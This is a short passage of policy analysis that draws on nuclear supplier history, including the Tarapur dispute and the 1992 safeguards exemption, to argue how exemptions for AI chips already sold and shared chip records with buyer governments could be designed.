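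After the Tarapur dispute, India insisted on American support for a fuel reserve that could last its reactors' lifetime. This is strong evidence that changing old terms makes a buyer demand more protection later. In 1992 the suppliers avoided changing old terms by exempting existing contracts from the full-scope safeguards condition, but Russia and China then used old agreements to justify new reactors. An exemption for chips already sold should therefore list their serial numbers, so that an owner cannot add new chips under an old agreement. The exemption would still leave a security risk, because Chinese companies could go on renting the listed chips.

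**Shared records.** Under the 1963 trilateral agreement, the IAEA gave the United States and Japan the same inventory. This is evidence that sharing can work, but nothing shows that it made the arrangement acceptable to Japan or reduced resentment. Malaysia's request for importers' names is more direct evidence of demand for shared records. The United States could give each buyer's government the records for chips in that government's country, if it trusted the government not to warn smugglers.
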